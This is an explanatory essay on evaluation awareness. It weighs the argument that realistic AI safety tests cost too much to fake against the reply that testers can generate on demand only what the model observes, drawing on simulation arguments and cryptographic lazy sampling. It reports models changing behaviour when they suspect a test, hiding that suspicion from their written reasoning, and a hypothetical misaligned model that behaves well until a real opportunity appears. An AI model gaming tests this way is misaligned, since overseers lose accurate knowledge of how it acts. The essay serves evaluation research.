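# Faking Only What an AI Model Observes: A Reply to the Claim That Realistic Tests Cost Too Much

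## Why might a convincing test cost too much, and what is the reply?

Companies that build AI models test them before release, partly to find out how they will behave once people use them. In a typical safety test, the testers put the model into an invented situation, such as a job at a fictional company, give it an opportunity to do something harmful, and record what it does. This shows how the model behaves in real use only if it would act the same way there. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether a model can recognise a test, and how much work testers would have to do to make a test pass for real use, which is called the faking burden.

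According to one argument, convincing tests of the most capable models take too much work. The tester has to fake a whole world, which is much harder than finding a flaw in it, and the model only has to find a flaw. The reply is that a tester could fake only the part of the world that the model looks at, when it looks, just as a video game engine draws only the part of the landscape in front of the player.

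### What a model receives

A large language model takes in text (and often images or sound) and produces text. The prompt is the text that opens an exchange, and it usually combines standing instructions from the company running the service with a user's request. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a command. A separate program carries it out and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to produce its next step. An episode is one run of this loop, from the first prompt to the end of the task.

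An agent that repairs a company's software observes only the text that some program passes to it. *Entanglement Between an AI and Its Environment* (2026) lists a code repository, various tools and a channel to the user as things that might connect a present-day agent to its surroundings. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes a small formal model built on the same fact, in which the AI receives only an observation of a scenario through an interface. The observed slice is everything that reaches the AI this way during an episode, plus anything it carries over from earlier episodes, such as saved notes.

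Deployment means real use, but a tester and a customer can type the same request. The difference is that in a test, the email the model sends is never delivered and the money it moves isn't real. Even this distinction is less clear when a company tries out a new model on a fraction of its real users, because the company is then testing and deploying at once.

A trained model's output depends on its input and on some randomness in how it picks words. If a test and a real episode present exactly the same input, the model will respond to both in the same way, or at least with the same probabilities. It can treat them differently only where something in the observed slice differs. Two abilities matter here. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test as a test, and deployment awareness is its ability to recognise real use as real. In terms of probability, a model that keeps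 track of the odds would revise them after each observation like this:

new odds of test to deployment = old odds × P(observation | test) / P(observation | deployment)

An observation that almost never occurs in real use raises the odds that the model is being tested, and one that almost never occurs in tests raises the odds that it is deployed. A model can be good at recognising tests but poor at recognising deployment, or the reverse. For this argument, models only need to act as if they have beliefs and goals, whether or not they really do.

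Models do act on such differences. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, in which people who know the conditions of a test change their behaviour. It also describes an early case from 2024, when Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus was searching a set of documents and remarked that one out-of-place sentence was probably there to test it. Such a remark does no harm by itself, but a change in behaviour does. Hua et al. (2026) produced a benign example of such a change in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, by training a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) when it was being evaluated. The model then wrote more of them in evaluations than in deployment, so evaluations alone would have given a wrong estimate of its coding habits.

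Hua et al. put that behaviour in on purpose, so their result shows that the gap can exist, but not how common it is. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, described more direct evidence in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When he and his colleagues removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated, covert behaviour (roughly, withholding or distorting information that the user should have had) increased. The model had been behaving covertly less often because it suspected a test. OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

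### The argument that faking costs too much

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long argued that an advanced AI would see through staged worlds. He is responding to a proposal to train the AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times, in the hope that it will still suspect a simulation when it reaches the real world and so behave well. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the book's website, argues that the real world would be the first place large enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and the first with far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. It adds that the real world reacts in ways no operator could stage. If a superhuman AI makes a clever trade on the stock market, a billion trades by human-level traders may follow within a day. An operator could generate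 that many trades, but could not make them respond intelligently to a move the operator does not understand.

That version concerns a superintelligence, but two researchers in Prague have put forward one that needs much less. Vojtěch Kovařík, a game theorist at Czech Technical University and Charles University, and Tomáš Gavenčiak, a computer scientist, run a project called Understanding the Limitations of AI Oversight. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that evaluations must account for strategic models if they are to stay informative about deployment. In June 2026, Kovařík and Gavenčiak published a post, *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* Its main idea is to treat realism as a question of price. A model can estimate how much the test would have cost to create, and consider whether anyone would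 have paid that much, without first settling whether it is in a test.

The post considers a model that is capable enough to do serious harm, has goals that conflict with its developers', makes plans, and knows broadly how developers train, test and deploy models. Kovařík and Gavenčiak ask whether testing before release would catch such a model, without claiming that one is likely. The model they imagine behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it has strong evidence that an opportunity is genuine.

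Some situations provide no such evidence because they are easy to fake. It takes a minute to type a message claiming control of a country's nuclear arsenal and asking whether to threaten the world on the model's behalf. Running a published benchmark costs perhaps a few hundred dollars. In both cases, the model should assume it is being tested and behave well. The post also describes two situations that would be expensive to fake. In one, a state uses a model to spy on a foreign country, with open internet access and a free choice of targets. In the other, a model helps an AI company build its next system and has access to research data, internal messages and colleagues who answer. A fake costs more when the scenario involves real companies and people the model already knows a good deal about, when it includes a large volume of consistent data, when the model can choose what to look at, and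 when the model can act and watch the results.

Put as premises, the faking-burden argument runs as follows.

1. A safety test shows how a model will act in deployment only if the model cannot reliably tell the two apart.
2. To keep the model from telling them apart, the tester must get every relevant detail of the test world right. Each detail must agree with all the others and with what the model already knows.
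3. The model needs only one flaw, or a few oddities that would be unlikely to occur together in the real world.
4. As tasks become more complex, the details multiply and the possible conflicts between them multiply faster, so the faking burden grows faster than the work of spotting a fake.
5. For some tasks the faking burden therefore exceeds what any tester would pay, and a capable model can work this out.
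6. These tasks include the ones in which a model could do the most harm.

According to this argument, such a model could pass every test that anyone can afford and still misbehave in a situation that is too expensive to stage as a test. Its developers would learn nothing from the test results about how it would behave in that situation.

The premises about flaws depend on the premise about price. In the real world, the model finds no telling flaw because there is none to find. The absence of flaws is informative because the model believes a fake of this size would have contained some. If testers could produce flawless fakes cheaply, finding no flaws would not be evidence of anything.

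The third premise has a stronger and a weaker wording. In an earlier version of the post, the AI needs to find only "one inconsistency", while in the June text it needs a handful of oddities that are jointly implausible. The weaker wording is better because real offices are full of wrong dates, missing files and colleagues who contradict each other, and a model that treated any single inconsistency as proof of a test would suspect a test nearly everywhere. The asymmetry remains, since a few oddities are still far fewer than all the details the tester has to get right.

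The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is supported partly by arithmetic. Among *n* facts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair might conflict. Ten facts make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make 499,500, and some conflicts only show up among three or more facts. Kovařík and Gavenčiak compare the tester to a novelist, who has to keep track of everything, while the reader only needs to spot one hole in the plot. In *The Argument*, a summary of their wider position, they draw on the theory of computation to suggest that checking a suspected contradiction is plausibly easier than building a scenario that contains none. They have not proved any of this and call it a conjecture. A proof would need an exact measure of how complex a task is, which does not yet exist.

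The number of pairs of facts shows that the work of keeping a test consistent could grow quickly, but not how quickly it does grow. Most pairs are unrelated (the colour of the office carpet doesn't constrain the quarterly accounts), and a tester who starts from a real company's records gets a lot of consistency without extra work.

### The reply

In the post's espionage example, Kovařík and Gavenčiak reason that the model can pick its targets at random, so a few prepared facades would not be enough, and the fake would have to contain everything the model might look at. A tester who has to finish the world before the episode starts must prepare for all of that. But the model actually looks at only a tiny fraction of it, and a tester who can build while the episode runs has to supply only that fraction.

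A commenter under the post made nearly this point, arguing that a language model cannot know that the environment around it exists at all. The environment could be "generated cheaply on demand", and the testers could roll the episode back whenever the model strayed off the prepared path or noticed a contradiction. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument contains an older, similar idea about whole simulated civilisations.

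1. Whatever a model concludes about its situation, it concludes from its observed slice and from what it learned in training.
2. The slice is bounded. The context window, the number of tool requests and the time allowed for the task together set an observation budget, a limit on how much the model can look at or ask for in an episode.
3. A detail that never enters the slice cannot give the test away. Only the slice has to hold together, with itself and with the model's prior knowledge.
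4. The tester can make up a detail when the model asks for it, and can check it first against a state record, a list of everything already shown.
5. If a contradiction gets through and the model notices, the tester can rewind: return the model to an earlier point in the episode and continue differently, so that it keeps no trace of what followed.

The amount that must be faked therefore depends on how much the model observes, not on the size of the world it appears to be in.

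Suppose testers want to know whether a model would help conceal a fraud. They tell it that it is auditing a firm with an archive of 40,000 emails, though no archive exists. When the model asks for the messages from one week in March, the testers' program checks the state record for what the model has already seen about the firm, has a second model write messages that fit, returns them, and adds them to the record. If the model being tested opens 60 emails, the second model has to write only those 60, which form 1,770 pairs that might contradict each other. The full archive would have about 800 million such pairs. Choosing emails at random doesn't help the model being tested, because the testers never have to guess which ones it will open. Graphics programmers call this technique lazy rendering, and its counterpart in testing is generation on demand.

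The example also shows that an answer can commit the testers to more than it states. If the model searches the archive for a supplier's name and gets three emails back, the result also implies that the other 39,997 do not mention the supplier, and the testers have to keep every message they write from then on consistent with that.

A language model is simple to rewind. The numbers set by training do not change during an ordinary episode, so the model retains only the text. If the tester deletes the last exchange, the model that reads the shortened text is in the same position as before that exchange. The tester must know when to rewind, which is easy when the model voices its suspicion, but models do not always do so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos model behaving as if it knew it was being evaluated while its written reasoning showed no trace of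 this. Kovařík accepts in his answer to the commenter that this kind of staging is possible in principle, but doubts that it would be cheap.

### Where the two arguments part

Accepting the reply means rejecting the second premise of the faking-burden argument, that the tester must get every relevant detail of the test world right. The tester only has to get right the details that the model observes. Much of the argument still holds. A test still loses its value if the model can tell it from deployment, and a few oddities in the slice of the world that the model observes are still enough to expose it. The premise about growing complexity also holds if the pairs of facts are counted within that slice instead of across the world.

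Because of this last point, the reply is not a refutation. A model needs a good deal of information to do a demanding job, and Kovařík and Gavenčiak stress that even the smallest set of facts sufficient for a task has to be consistent. If harder tasks require much more information, the cost of faking it still rises with difficulty, though from a lower starting point. The disagreement then depends on how much a model has to see to do a given job and how much it costs to make that information consistent, both of which could be measured. In *The Argument*, Kovařík and Gavenčiak write that their central conjecture is wrong if testers can generate consistent environments cheaply. They say they would be persuaded by a generator that fools the best AI judges across realistic, information-rich tasks at a reasonable price.

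The reply also depends on the tester being able to control both what the model remembers and every channel through which it receives information, and to produce each answer in time.

Testers can safely ignore details the model doesn't observe only if they control every channel through which it gets information. If the auditor in the example can open a real web page, it sees material the testers did not write and can compare the invented firm with real registers and news.

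A tester who needs time to produce an answer can pause a model that works through text and sees no clock, because the model does not experience the delay. A live voice call allows no such pause. Some answers are also beyond the tester, however much time is available. In the stock market example, which requires a billion intelligent trades, the tester would know exactly which question to answer but would be unable to answer it.

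Safe rewinding depends on controlling the model's memory. Deleting text from the episode removes everything the model learned from it only if the text was the sole record. If the model has saved a note about a contradiction somewhere the tester cannot reach, it can read the note after the rewind and find evidence of both the contradiction and the attempt to erase it.

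## How can a simulation leave out most of its world?

A game engine is the program that turns a video game's data into pictures on the screen, usually dozens of times a second. Most objects in the game world are behind the player, behind a wall or too far away to see, so the engine works out which ones are in the camera's view and skips the rest. It draws distant objects that are still visible in less detail. In *Astronomy, Space Exploration and the Great Filter*, a 2015 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a self-described expert in computer graphics explained that programs also compute only the paths of light that will reach the camera.

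Some games do not even store the landscape. In procedural generation, a fixed rule computes the terrain when the player arrives, using a starting number, called the seed, and the position on the map. The same seed and position always produce the same hill, so a player who leaves and comes back finds it unchanged. The game needs to store only the player's changes, such as a tunnel through the hill.

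A game engine can skip anything that doesn't affect the picture, but some things off screen do affect it. A lamp behind the player, for example, still lights the wall ahead. A simulation can save more work if it tolerates small errors, as some emulators do. Emulators are programs that imitate an old games console on a newer computer. According to *Simulation Inferences*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, some emulators of Nintendo's SNES console run on a 300 MHz processor, while highly accurate ones need 3,000 MHz.

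### Bostrom's estimate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same way of saving computation to simulations of whole civilisations. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they acquire enormous computing power, nearly all that acquire it choose not to run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The argument only works if that computing power is enough to run these simulations.

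Bostrom considers it obviously infeasible to simulate the entire universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics. But the simulator only has to prevent the simulated people from noticing anything irregular. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. It can store distant stars in a highly compressed form, because people observe only a few of their properties. The simulator may have to run large objects in inhabited places continuously, but it can make up microscopic detail when someone looks. An image from an electron microscope has to look right, but the person using the microscope usually can't check it against unobserved parts of the microscopic world. Bostrom makes an exception for computers, because their hidden workings produce results that people can check.

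He concludes that simulating brains would account for most of the cost. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, while the senses deliver at most about 10⁸ bits per second. His estimate for all of human mental history is therefore a sum over brains:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second

Bostrom estimates that simulating all of human mental history would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (His 2001 draft gave 10³² to 10³⁵.) Multiplying his inputs actually gives about 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, more than ten times the published range, but as he says, an error of this size hardly matters. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even if the simulation took 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations, that computer would finish it in 15 millionths of a second.

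This estimate leaves out the world around the brains because Bostrom thinks simulating it would take comparatively little computation. But someone testing an AI model has to run the model whether its surroundings are real or fake, so the faking burden consists entirely of the part Bostrom leaves out. His figure for the senses doesn't settle how large that part is either, because it limits the size of the answer the simulator must deliver but not the work of finding it. For example, the best move in a chess position can be written in a few characters even if finding it takes a great deal of computation.

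Bostrom's simulator also keeps track of what every simulated person believes, so it can tell when someone is about to look and fill in detail as needed. If people notice an error, it can edit their brains to remove their awareness of it. It can also skip back a few seconds and rerun events to avoid the error.

### How the cost grows

The LessWrong discussion was about the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that might explain why no alien civilisation has visibly spread through space. The original post rejected the idea that we live in a simulation, partly on the grounds that simulating an object in detail takes at least as many resources as the object itself. The graphics expert replied that this is true only of a simulation that computes everything.

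To simulate a universe of size *N* for a time *T*, a program that updates every cell of a regular grid needs memory proportional to *N* and does work proportional to *N* × *T*. If the universe contains *M* observers, each of complexity *C*, a program that computes only the observers and what they observe would need memory proportional to *M* × *C* and do work proportional to *M* × *C* × *T*, neither of which depends on the size of the universe. For a world with a trillion parts and one observer as complex as a million of them, the first program does about a million times as much work as the second.

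The commenter had built programs that draw whole planets in real time, but offered no proof of the formula and described the second program as hypothetical. Another participant asked how the simulators would know someone was doing an experiment, and warned that thinly simulated data might contain statistical oddities. One reply was that scientists talk about their experiments. A simulator could wait until the physicists at a particle collider went to look at their data, and then generate only the readings on the screen. It is harder to answer the objection that the formula fails in worlds where computers solve very hard problems.

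The formula also omits the work of keeping the observations consistent, even though the number of pairs that might conflict grows faster than the number of observations. Procedural terrain avoids most of this work because a single rule generates all the terrain. No comparable rule generates ten years of a company's email in which every message agrees with the rest.

### Does the answer survive the physics?

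Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates how much energy a simulation would need if it did compute everything. Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, starts from the principle that storing and processing information takes energy. He works out the most information that a region of space can hold, which depends on the area of its boundary, and multiplies that amount by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. He considers three cases, and the first two simulate detail down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ centimetres.

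| What the computer simulates | Information (bits) | Minimum energy (erg) | Why Vazza rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ | This is far more energy than the universe contains |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | about 3 × 10⁵⁹ | It would take the mass of a whole star cluster, converted to energy, for every time step |
| The Earth at lower resolution | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ | Storage is possible, but the simulation would run far too slowly |

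Vazza bases the resolution of the third case, about 10⁻²¹ centimetres, on the most energetic neutrinos detected. Neutrinos can pass through the planet, so he argues that the simulation needs this resolution all the way through. Storing this version of the Earth would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about two minutes. But even a black hole working as a computer, the fastest that known physics allows, would take geological ages to simulate one second.

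Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, accepts that simulating an entire universe may well be infeasible but argues that this is unnecessary. He points out that graphics engines typically draw only what a player's character sees, and that procedural generation removes any limit on the size of the world a player can explore. Criticisms that assume a fully comprehensive simulation, including Vazza's, therefore "miss the point".

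Vazza made the third case coarser to give the idea a better chance, so "fully comprehensive" doesn't quite describe it. But it still computes the whole interior of the Earth at every moment, in case a neutrino comes through. A simulator working on demand would only have to produce the detectors' readings, so Bostrom's answer applies here too.

Vazza discusses something closer to Bostrom's proposal only at the end of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. He accepts that physics sets no obvious limit on simulating a single mind for which everything else is a detailed hallucination. With many minds, he argues, the simulation needs a consistent model of the world they share, and once they do physical experiments, that model must soon cover the Earth down to very small scales. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on the paper in the same journal, *Frontiers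 in Physics*. In a post about it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza asserts that the model must grow this way without arguing for it, and that observations only need to agree when someone checks. Vazza stood by his view in a social media post in April 2026.

The objection is fair, since Vazza attaches no calculation to this step, but Edge and Brown do not calculate the resources needed to keep many observers in agreement either. This dispute matters less for a test with only one model, which is close to the single mind that Vazza allows. The test's colleagues and customers correspond to the "shadow-people" in Bostrom's 2003 paper, whom the simulator portrays only well enough that the real observers notice nothing suspicious. Bostrom finds it unclear how much less computation they would need than real people. Testers face the same uncertainty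 when a model can question a fake colleague at length.

### What a tester can do

Jacob Cannell brought the idea to AI testing in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). He proposes testing AI agents in simulated worlds. The computation needed would hardly depend on how complex the world is, and would grow at most in proportion to the number of agents. The simplest version would be a text role-playing game in which agents type commands and a language model writes what each of them observes.

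Cannell's agents would grow up in a simulated world without modern technology and would have no concept of a computer. Bostrom similarly notes in his FAQ that simulated people may never have experienced anything outside their simulation. But a present-day language model has learned from a huge amount of writing about the real world, and can compare the test with what it learned. Cannell would withhold that knowledge, but a company can't do this when testing a model it has already trained on the internet.

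In one way, a tester can fill in detail more easily than Bostrom's simulator can. The simulator has to follow people's beliefs to know when they are about to look at something, whereas a model has to send a request to open a file.

Deciding what to put in the file is harder. In his FAQ, Bostrom imagines a superintelligent civilisation that has had eons to perfect its methods. A tester has only human writers, real documents to adapt and other language models, and a company testing its newest model may have no better model to write the test world. Bostrom also mentions dreams, which a human brain makes convincing even though they are full of anomalies. But people are much less critical when they are asleep, and a tester can't rely on a model being as easy to convince.

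Observers also differ in how much they take in. Edge and Brown quote the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimate that people use only about 10 of the trillion bits that reach their senses each moment. A person can look straight at a flaw and miss it. A language model may miss flaws too, but it can process every word in its context window and compare the first page with the last.

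Editing minds depends on being able to read them. Bostrom's simulator can easily read every mental state, and might anticipate where someone is about to look. A tester at the company that built the model can record every number it computes, but researchers can interpret only some of them. Cannell expects that inspecting an agent's mind at nearly every important decision might take too many resources, so he prefers to design worlds that the agents don't take for a test.

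Researchers can edit models to some extent. Hobbhahn and his colleagues removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated, and Hua et al. made their model act as if it were deployed by altering its internal activity while it ran. Neither method is as precise as deleting a single memory. Editing also makes the results harder to interpret, because the tester wants to learn about the unedited model that customers will use. If the edited model misbehaves, the tester still has to show that the edit removed only the model's suspicion and did not cause the misbehaviour. This problem hardly concerns Bostrom, whose simulator mainly has to keep people from noticing the simulation.

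Rewinding is the power of Bostrom's simulator that a tester can most nearly match, as long as the model has saved nothing outside the episode. The tester can try a different version of the scene after each rewind. But Bostrom's simulator knows when someone has noticed an error, even if they don't write it down. A tester who rewinds whenever the model writes that it suspects a test will remove those episodes and keep the ones in which the model suspected a test without writing so. The remaining transcripts will make the test look more convincing than it was.

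The comparison with Bostrom's simulator therefore supports one part of the reply to the faking-burden argument, that a tester can leave out what the model never observes. A tester does not need a superintelligence to leave out files that the model never opens, just as a game engine does not need one to skip the far side of a mountain. The comparison gives much less support to the claim that a tester can easily make the visible part convincing and repair any mistakes, because Bostrom relies on a simulator that is far more intelligent than the people it deceives and can read their minds. A tester with neither advantage has to get most of the visible details right the first time.

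## When is a world made on demand as good as a complete one?

Cryptographers and theoretical computer scientists have answered this question precisely for objects simpler than an office, such as data tables and networks. For some of these objects, they have proved that no observer can tell one made up during questioning from one that existed in full beforehand. For others, they have shown that, under standard assumptions, no program can produce convincing answers in a reasonable time.

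### A table filled in as questions arrive

The simplest example is a table that pairs every 128-bit string with a random 128-bit answer. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so no computer could store the table. Bellare and Rogaway's chapter *Pseudorandom Functions* describes a program that starts with an empty table and does the following each time a question arrives.

1. Look up the question in the table.
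2. If the table already has an answer, return it.
3. Otherwise, draw a 128-bit string at random, store it next to the question and return it.

Cryptographers call this lazy sampling. If an observer asks 1,000 different questions, the program stores 1,000 entries instead of 2¹²⁸. Each question and its answer together take 32 bytes, so all the entries take up 32 kilobytes.

To measure how well an observer can tell two programs apart, Bellare and Rogaway imagine a person in a room with a terminal. The person types questions to a computer outside and has to work out which of the two programs it is running. The observer's advantage is a difference between two probabilities:

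advantage = P(observer says "program A" | A is running) − P(observer says "program A" | B is running)

If program A has the complete table and program B fills it in lazily, the advantage is exactly zero. There are *N*ᴺ possible complete tables, where *N* = 2¹²⁸, and *N*ᴺ⁻ᵐ of them contain any given list of answers to *m* different questions, so a table chosen at random gives that list with probability 1/*N*ᵐ. Program B draws each answer separately with probability 1/*N*, so it also gives the list with probability 1/*N*ᵐ. Even an observer with unlimited computing power who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers gains no advantage, because those answers are equally likely in both cases.

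The proof assumes that the observer knows nothing about the table in advance. Suppose someone who has seen the complete table tells the observer the sum of ten of its entries. A lazy program that doesn't know about this hint will almost certainly give ten answers with a different sum. A language model has similar hints about any real company it read about in training, which is one reason to set a test in an invented company.

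The program can even do without the stored table. A textbook chapter hosted by Oregon State University, also titled *Pseudorandom Functions*, explains how to compute every answer from one short random key. A stretching program turns the key into two strings of the same length, then turns each of those into two more, and so on. After 128 rounds, the strings form a tree with 2¹²⁸ endpoints, one for each question. To answer a question, the program starts at the key and follows the question's 128 bits, going left for 0 and right for 1, and computes only the strings along that path.

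The key works like the seed of a procedurally generated landscape, so the same question always gets the same answer. But this method gives a weaker guarantee than lazy sampling. An observer with unlimited time could try every key, so the answers look random only to observers with limited computing power. Even this weaker guarantee depends on the unproved assumption that a good enough stretching program exists.

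### Answers that fit a single object

The entries in a random table are independent, so the program can contradict itself only by answering a repeated question differently. In most worlds, though, one answer restricts others. Computer scientists often study this with graphs, which are made up of points (vertices) and the connections between them (edges). In a social network, for example, the vertices are people and the edges are friendships.

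Biswas, Rubinfeld and Yodpinyanee (2017), in *Local-Access Generators for Basic Random Graph Models*, define a local access generator as a program that answers questions about a random graph without generating the whole graph. All its answers must be consistent with a single graph, drawn from a probability distribution very close to the intended one. Each answer must take far less computation than generating the full graph. These conditions must hold even if the questioner knows how the generator works and every random choice it has made so far, and chooses questions to make it fail.

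Suppose a network has a million people, numbered in order, and any two of them are friends with probability 1/1,000. An observer asks for the first friend on person 1's list, and the generator answers "person 812". This also settles that persons 2 to 811 are not friends of person 1. If the observer later asks for person 300's friends, the generator must not include person 1. The search for the supplier's name in the invented email archive had the same effect.

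The generator doesn't have to decide those 810 friendships one at a time. The probability that the next *k* people include no friend is 0.999ᵏ, so it can draw the length of the gap before the next friend in one step and record it. It can also pick a random friend of a person without working out how many friends that person has. Biswas, Rubinfeld and Yodpinyanee needed this method because they suspected that fixing the number first would make the generator too slow, since the number affects every friendship the person might have.

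Their generator can answer any number of questions. Some earlier generators only had to convince an observer who inspected a limited part of the graph. That weaker guarantee is enough for a tester who knows how much the model can observe.

Some generators don't need a state record. *Average-Case Local Computation Algorithms* (Biswas, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls a generator memoryless if it stores none of its previous answers and relies on a fixed string of random bits to keep its answers consistent. Several copies of such a generator can answer different questions at the same time without communicating, and the order of the questions doesn't affect the answers. A tester who had one could run the model's email, calendar and file tools as separate programs.

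### Looking right and being right

An object can pass every check an observer can make and still lack the property it is supposed to have. *On the Implementation of Huge Random Objects* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Nussboim, 2010) therefore uses two standards. A generator is indistinguishable from the real thing if observers do barely better than chance at telling its objects from real ones. It is truthful if every object it can produce has the required property.

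One of their examples is a random connected graph, in which a path leads from any vertex to any other. If a fair coin decides each edge, a graph with only 100 vertices is disconnected about once in 6 × 10²⁷ tries. An ordinary random graph is therefore indistinguishable from a random connected one, but it isn't truthful, because it can produce a disconnected graph. The problem can be worse if the edges come from a short key. Every key might produce a huge graph with one vertex that has no edges, and an observer who can check only a few thousand pairs would almost certainly miss it.

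Goldreich and colleagues make a generator truthful by building the required property into the object it generates. To generate a connected graph, for example, a program could put the vertices in a secret random order, join each one to the next, and toss a coin to decide whether to join each remaining pair. The graph is then certain to be connected. The probability that a question about any given pair hits one of the built-in edges is 2/*N*, where *N* is now the number of vertices. With 2¹²⁸ vertices, an observer who asks 1,000 questions gains an advantage of at most 6 × 10⁻³⁶.

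A tester who only wants to fool the model needs indistinguishability but not truthfulness. A model that can't remember earlier answers is even easier to fool, since it can't compare them. But truthfulness can matter for scoring. If testers ask a model to trace a payment through a network of shell companies and count finding no route as a failure, a route has to exist. Goldreich and colleagues also point out that someone with more computing power, or more information about how the generator works, may detect a flaw that the original observer could not.

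### Dead ends

Even if an answer contradicts nothing the generator has already said, it can still make a contradiction unavoidable later. Suppose the documents in an invented fraud case have already established three things:

- Anna or Ben approved the payment.
- If Anna approved it, Carla received a copy.
- If Ben approved it, Carla received a copy.

The model now asks whether Carla received a copy. The answer "no" is consistent with each of the three statements taken separately, but it means that neither Anna nor Ben approved the payment, although one of them must have. A generator has to give answers that leave at least one complete, consistent world possible.

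The dead end is easy to foresee in this case. But if there are many statements, each involving three or more facts, checking whether a consistent world remains possible is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in all cases. Whether such a method exists is the unsolved P versus NP question.

A generator can avoid dead ends if the facts don't restrict each other too tightly. Dong and Mani (2024), in *Random local access for sampling k-SAT solutions*, study conditions that each rule out one combination of values for *k* yes-or-no facts. Their generator gives the value of any fact on request, and its answers all fit one random solution to all the conditions, whatever order the questions come in. The time it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of facts. The guarantee holds if no fact appears in more than 2 to the power *k*/400 conditions, up to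 a constant factor.

With 4,000 facts in each condition, that restriction allows each fact to appear in only about 1,000 conditions, whereas a solution is certain to exist for anything up to about 10¹²⁰⁰. Much of the gap comes from requiring a typical random solution. Dong and Mani note that earlier researchers accepted any consistent solution, however unusual, and could allow about 2 to the power *k*/10 conditions per fact, which is roughly 10¹²⁰ here. A tester's task lies between these two, since an invented company has to be plausible but doesn't have to be a random draw from all possible companies.

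### Planting the solution first

A tester can also avoid dead ends by settling the important facts before the episode begins. If the tester decides at the start that Anna approved the payment and Carla received a copy, the generator can answer every question about the approval from those two facts, without having to search for a consistent story as it goes.

The same trick makes some hard mathematical problems easy. As Biswas, Cao and colleagues recall, Bach showed in 1988 how to generate random numbers together with their prime factors, although factoring a given number is widely considered hard. Their own program similarly generates a random graph together with a maximal independent set, a group of vertices with no edges between them to which no other vertex can be added. If the graph has enough edges, the program can quickly determine whether a vertex belongs to the group. Generating the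 graph first and then running the best existing method for finding such a group would take much longer.

Goldreich and colleagues plant a Hamiltonian cycle in a graph, a route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to the start. Finding such a route can be extremely hard. But a generator that fixes the route in advance can compute which vertex comes a trillion trillion steps after a given one, and how far apart any two vertices are along the route.

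Planting works when the generator chooses the problem. If the observer chooses it, the generator may have to solve it. Goldreich and colleagues describe this case with a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse. If a world contains a machine that can reverse the function, the observer can pick an input, calculate the output and ask the machine for an input that produces it. The observer can check the reply at once, but no efficient generator can produce a correct one.

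Even a small object can be impossible to fake in practice. A hash function turns long strings into shorter ones, so some pairs of strings must share a hash, but for a good hash function it is infeasible to find such a pair. If a world is supposed to contain such a pair, the generator cannot produce it, and an observer can detect a fake by calculating two hashes.

### Questions about the whole object

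Lazy sampling is also harder when one question depends on a huge number of entries. Suppose each of the 2¹²⁸ questions in the table has a random yes-or-no answer, and the observer asks whether the number of yeses between two points in the table is odd or even. If there are 10³⁰ answers between those points, the program can't draw them one at a time and count the yeses.

Goldreich and colleagues show that a generator can still answer such questions perfectly. In one method, the program draws at random, for each position that comes up, whether the number of yeses up to that point is odd or even, and stores this parity instead of the answers. If the parities at positions 49 and 10³⁰ differ, the stretch from 50 to 10³⁰ contains an odd number of yeses. The program needs only two lookups, and it finds any single answer the same way, treating it as a stretch of length one.

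Exact counts take more steps. The generator first draws the total number of yeses for the whole table, then draws how many of them fall in each half, and keeps dividing only the parts it needs. Similarly, a tester can decide that three of the 40,000 messages in the email archive mention the supplier before writing any of them. When the model opens a message, it is already settled whether that message should be one of the three.

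Each of these methods is designed for a particular kind of question, but a model that can search an archive freely might search for the largest payment the firm ever made, the first mention of a project, or everyone who never replied to a certain person. Each answer implies something about every message in the archive, so the tester must either have planned for it or keep later messages consistent with it.

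The tester also has less freedom when imitating something that already exists. The generators described so far imitate a random object, so any typical one will do. In *Generative Models of Huge Objects*, Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold (2023) study how to imitate one particular object that is too large to read in full. They find that problems already solved for random objects become much harder and sometimes impossible. One such problem is preserving the total number of yeses in a huge table. For a random table, a standard formula gives the probabilities for dividing the total between the two halves. For a particular table, the program has to estimate the division from samples. The errors build up as the parts get smaller, so the program has to stop dividing early and finish by another method. A tester who bases a fake firm closely on a real one has the same difficulty with every total that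 the AI model might already have learned.

### Do contradictions outrun details?

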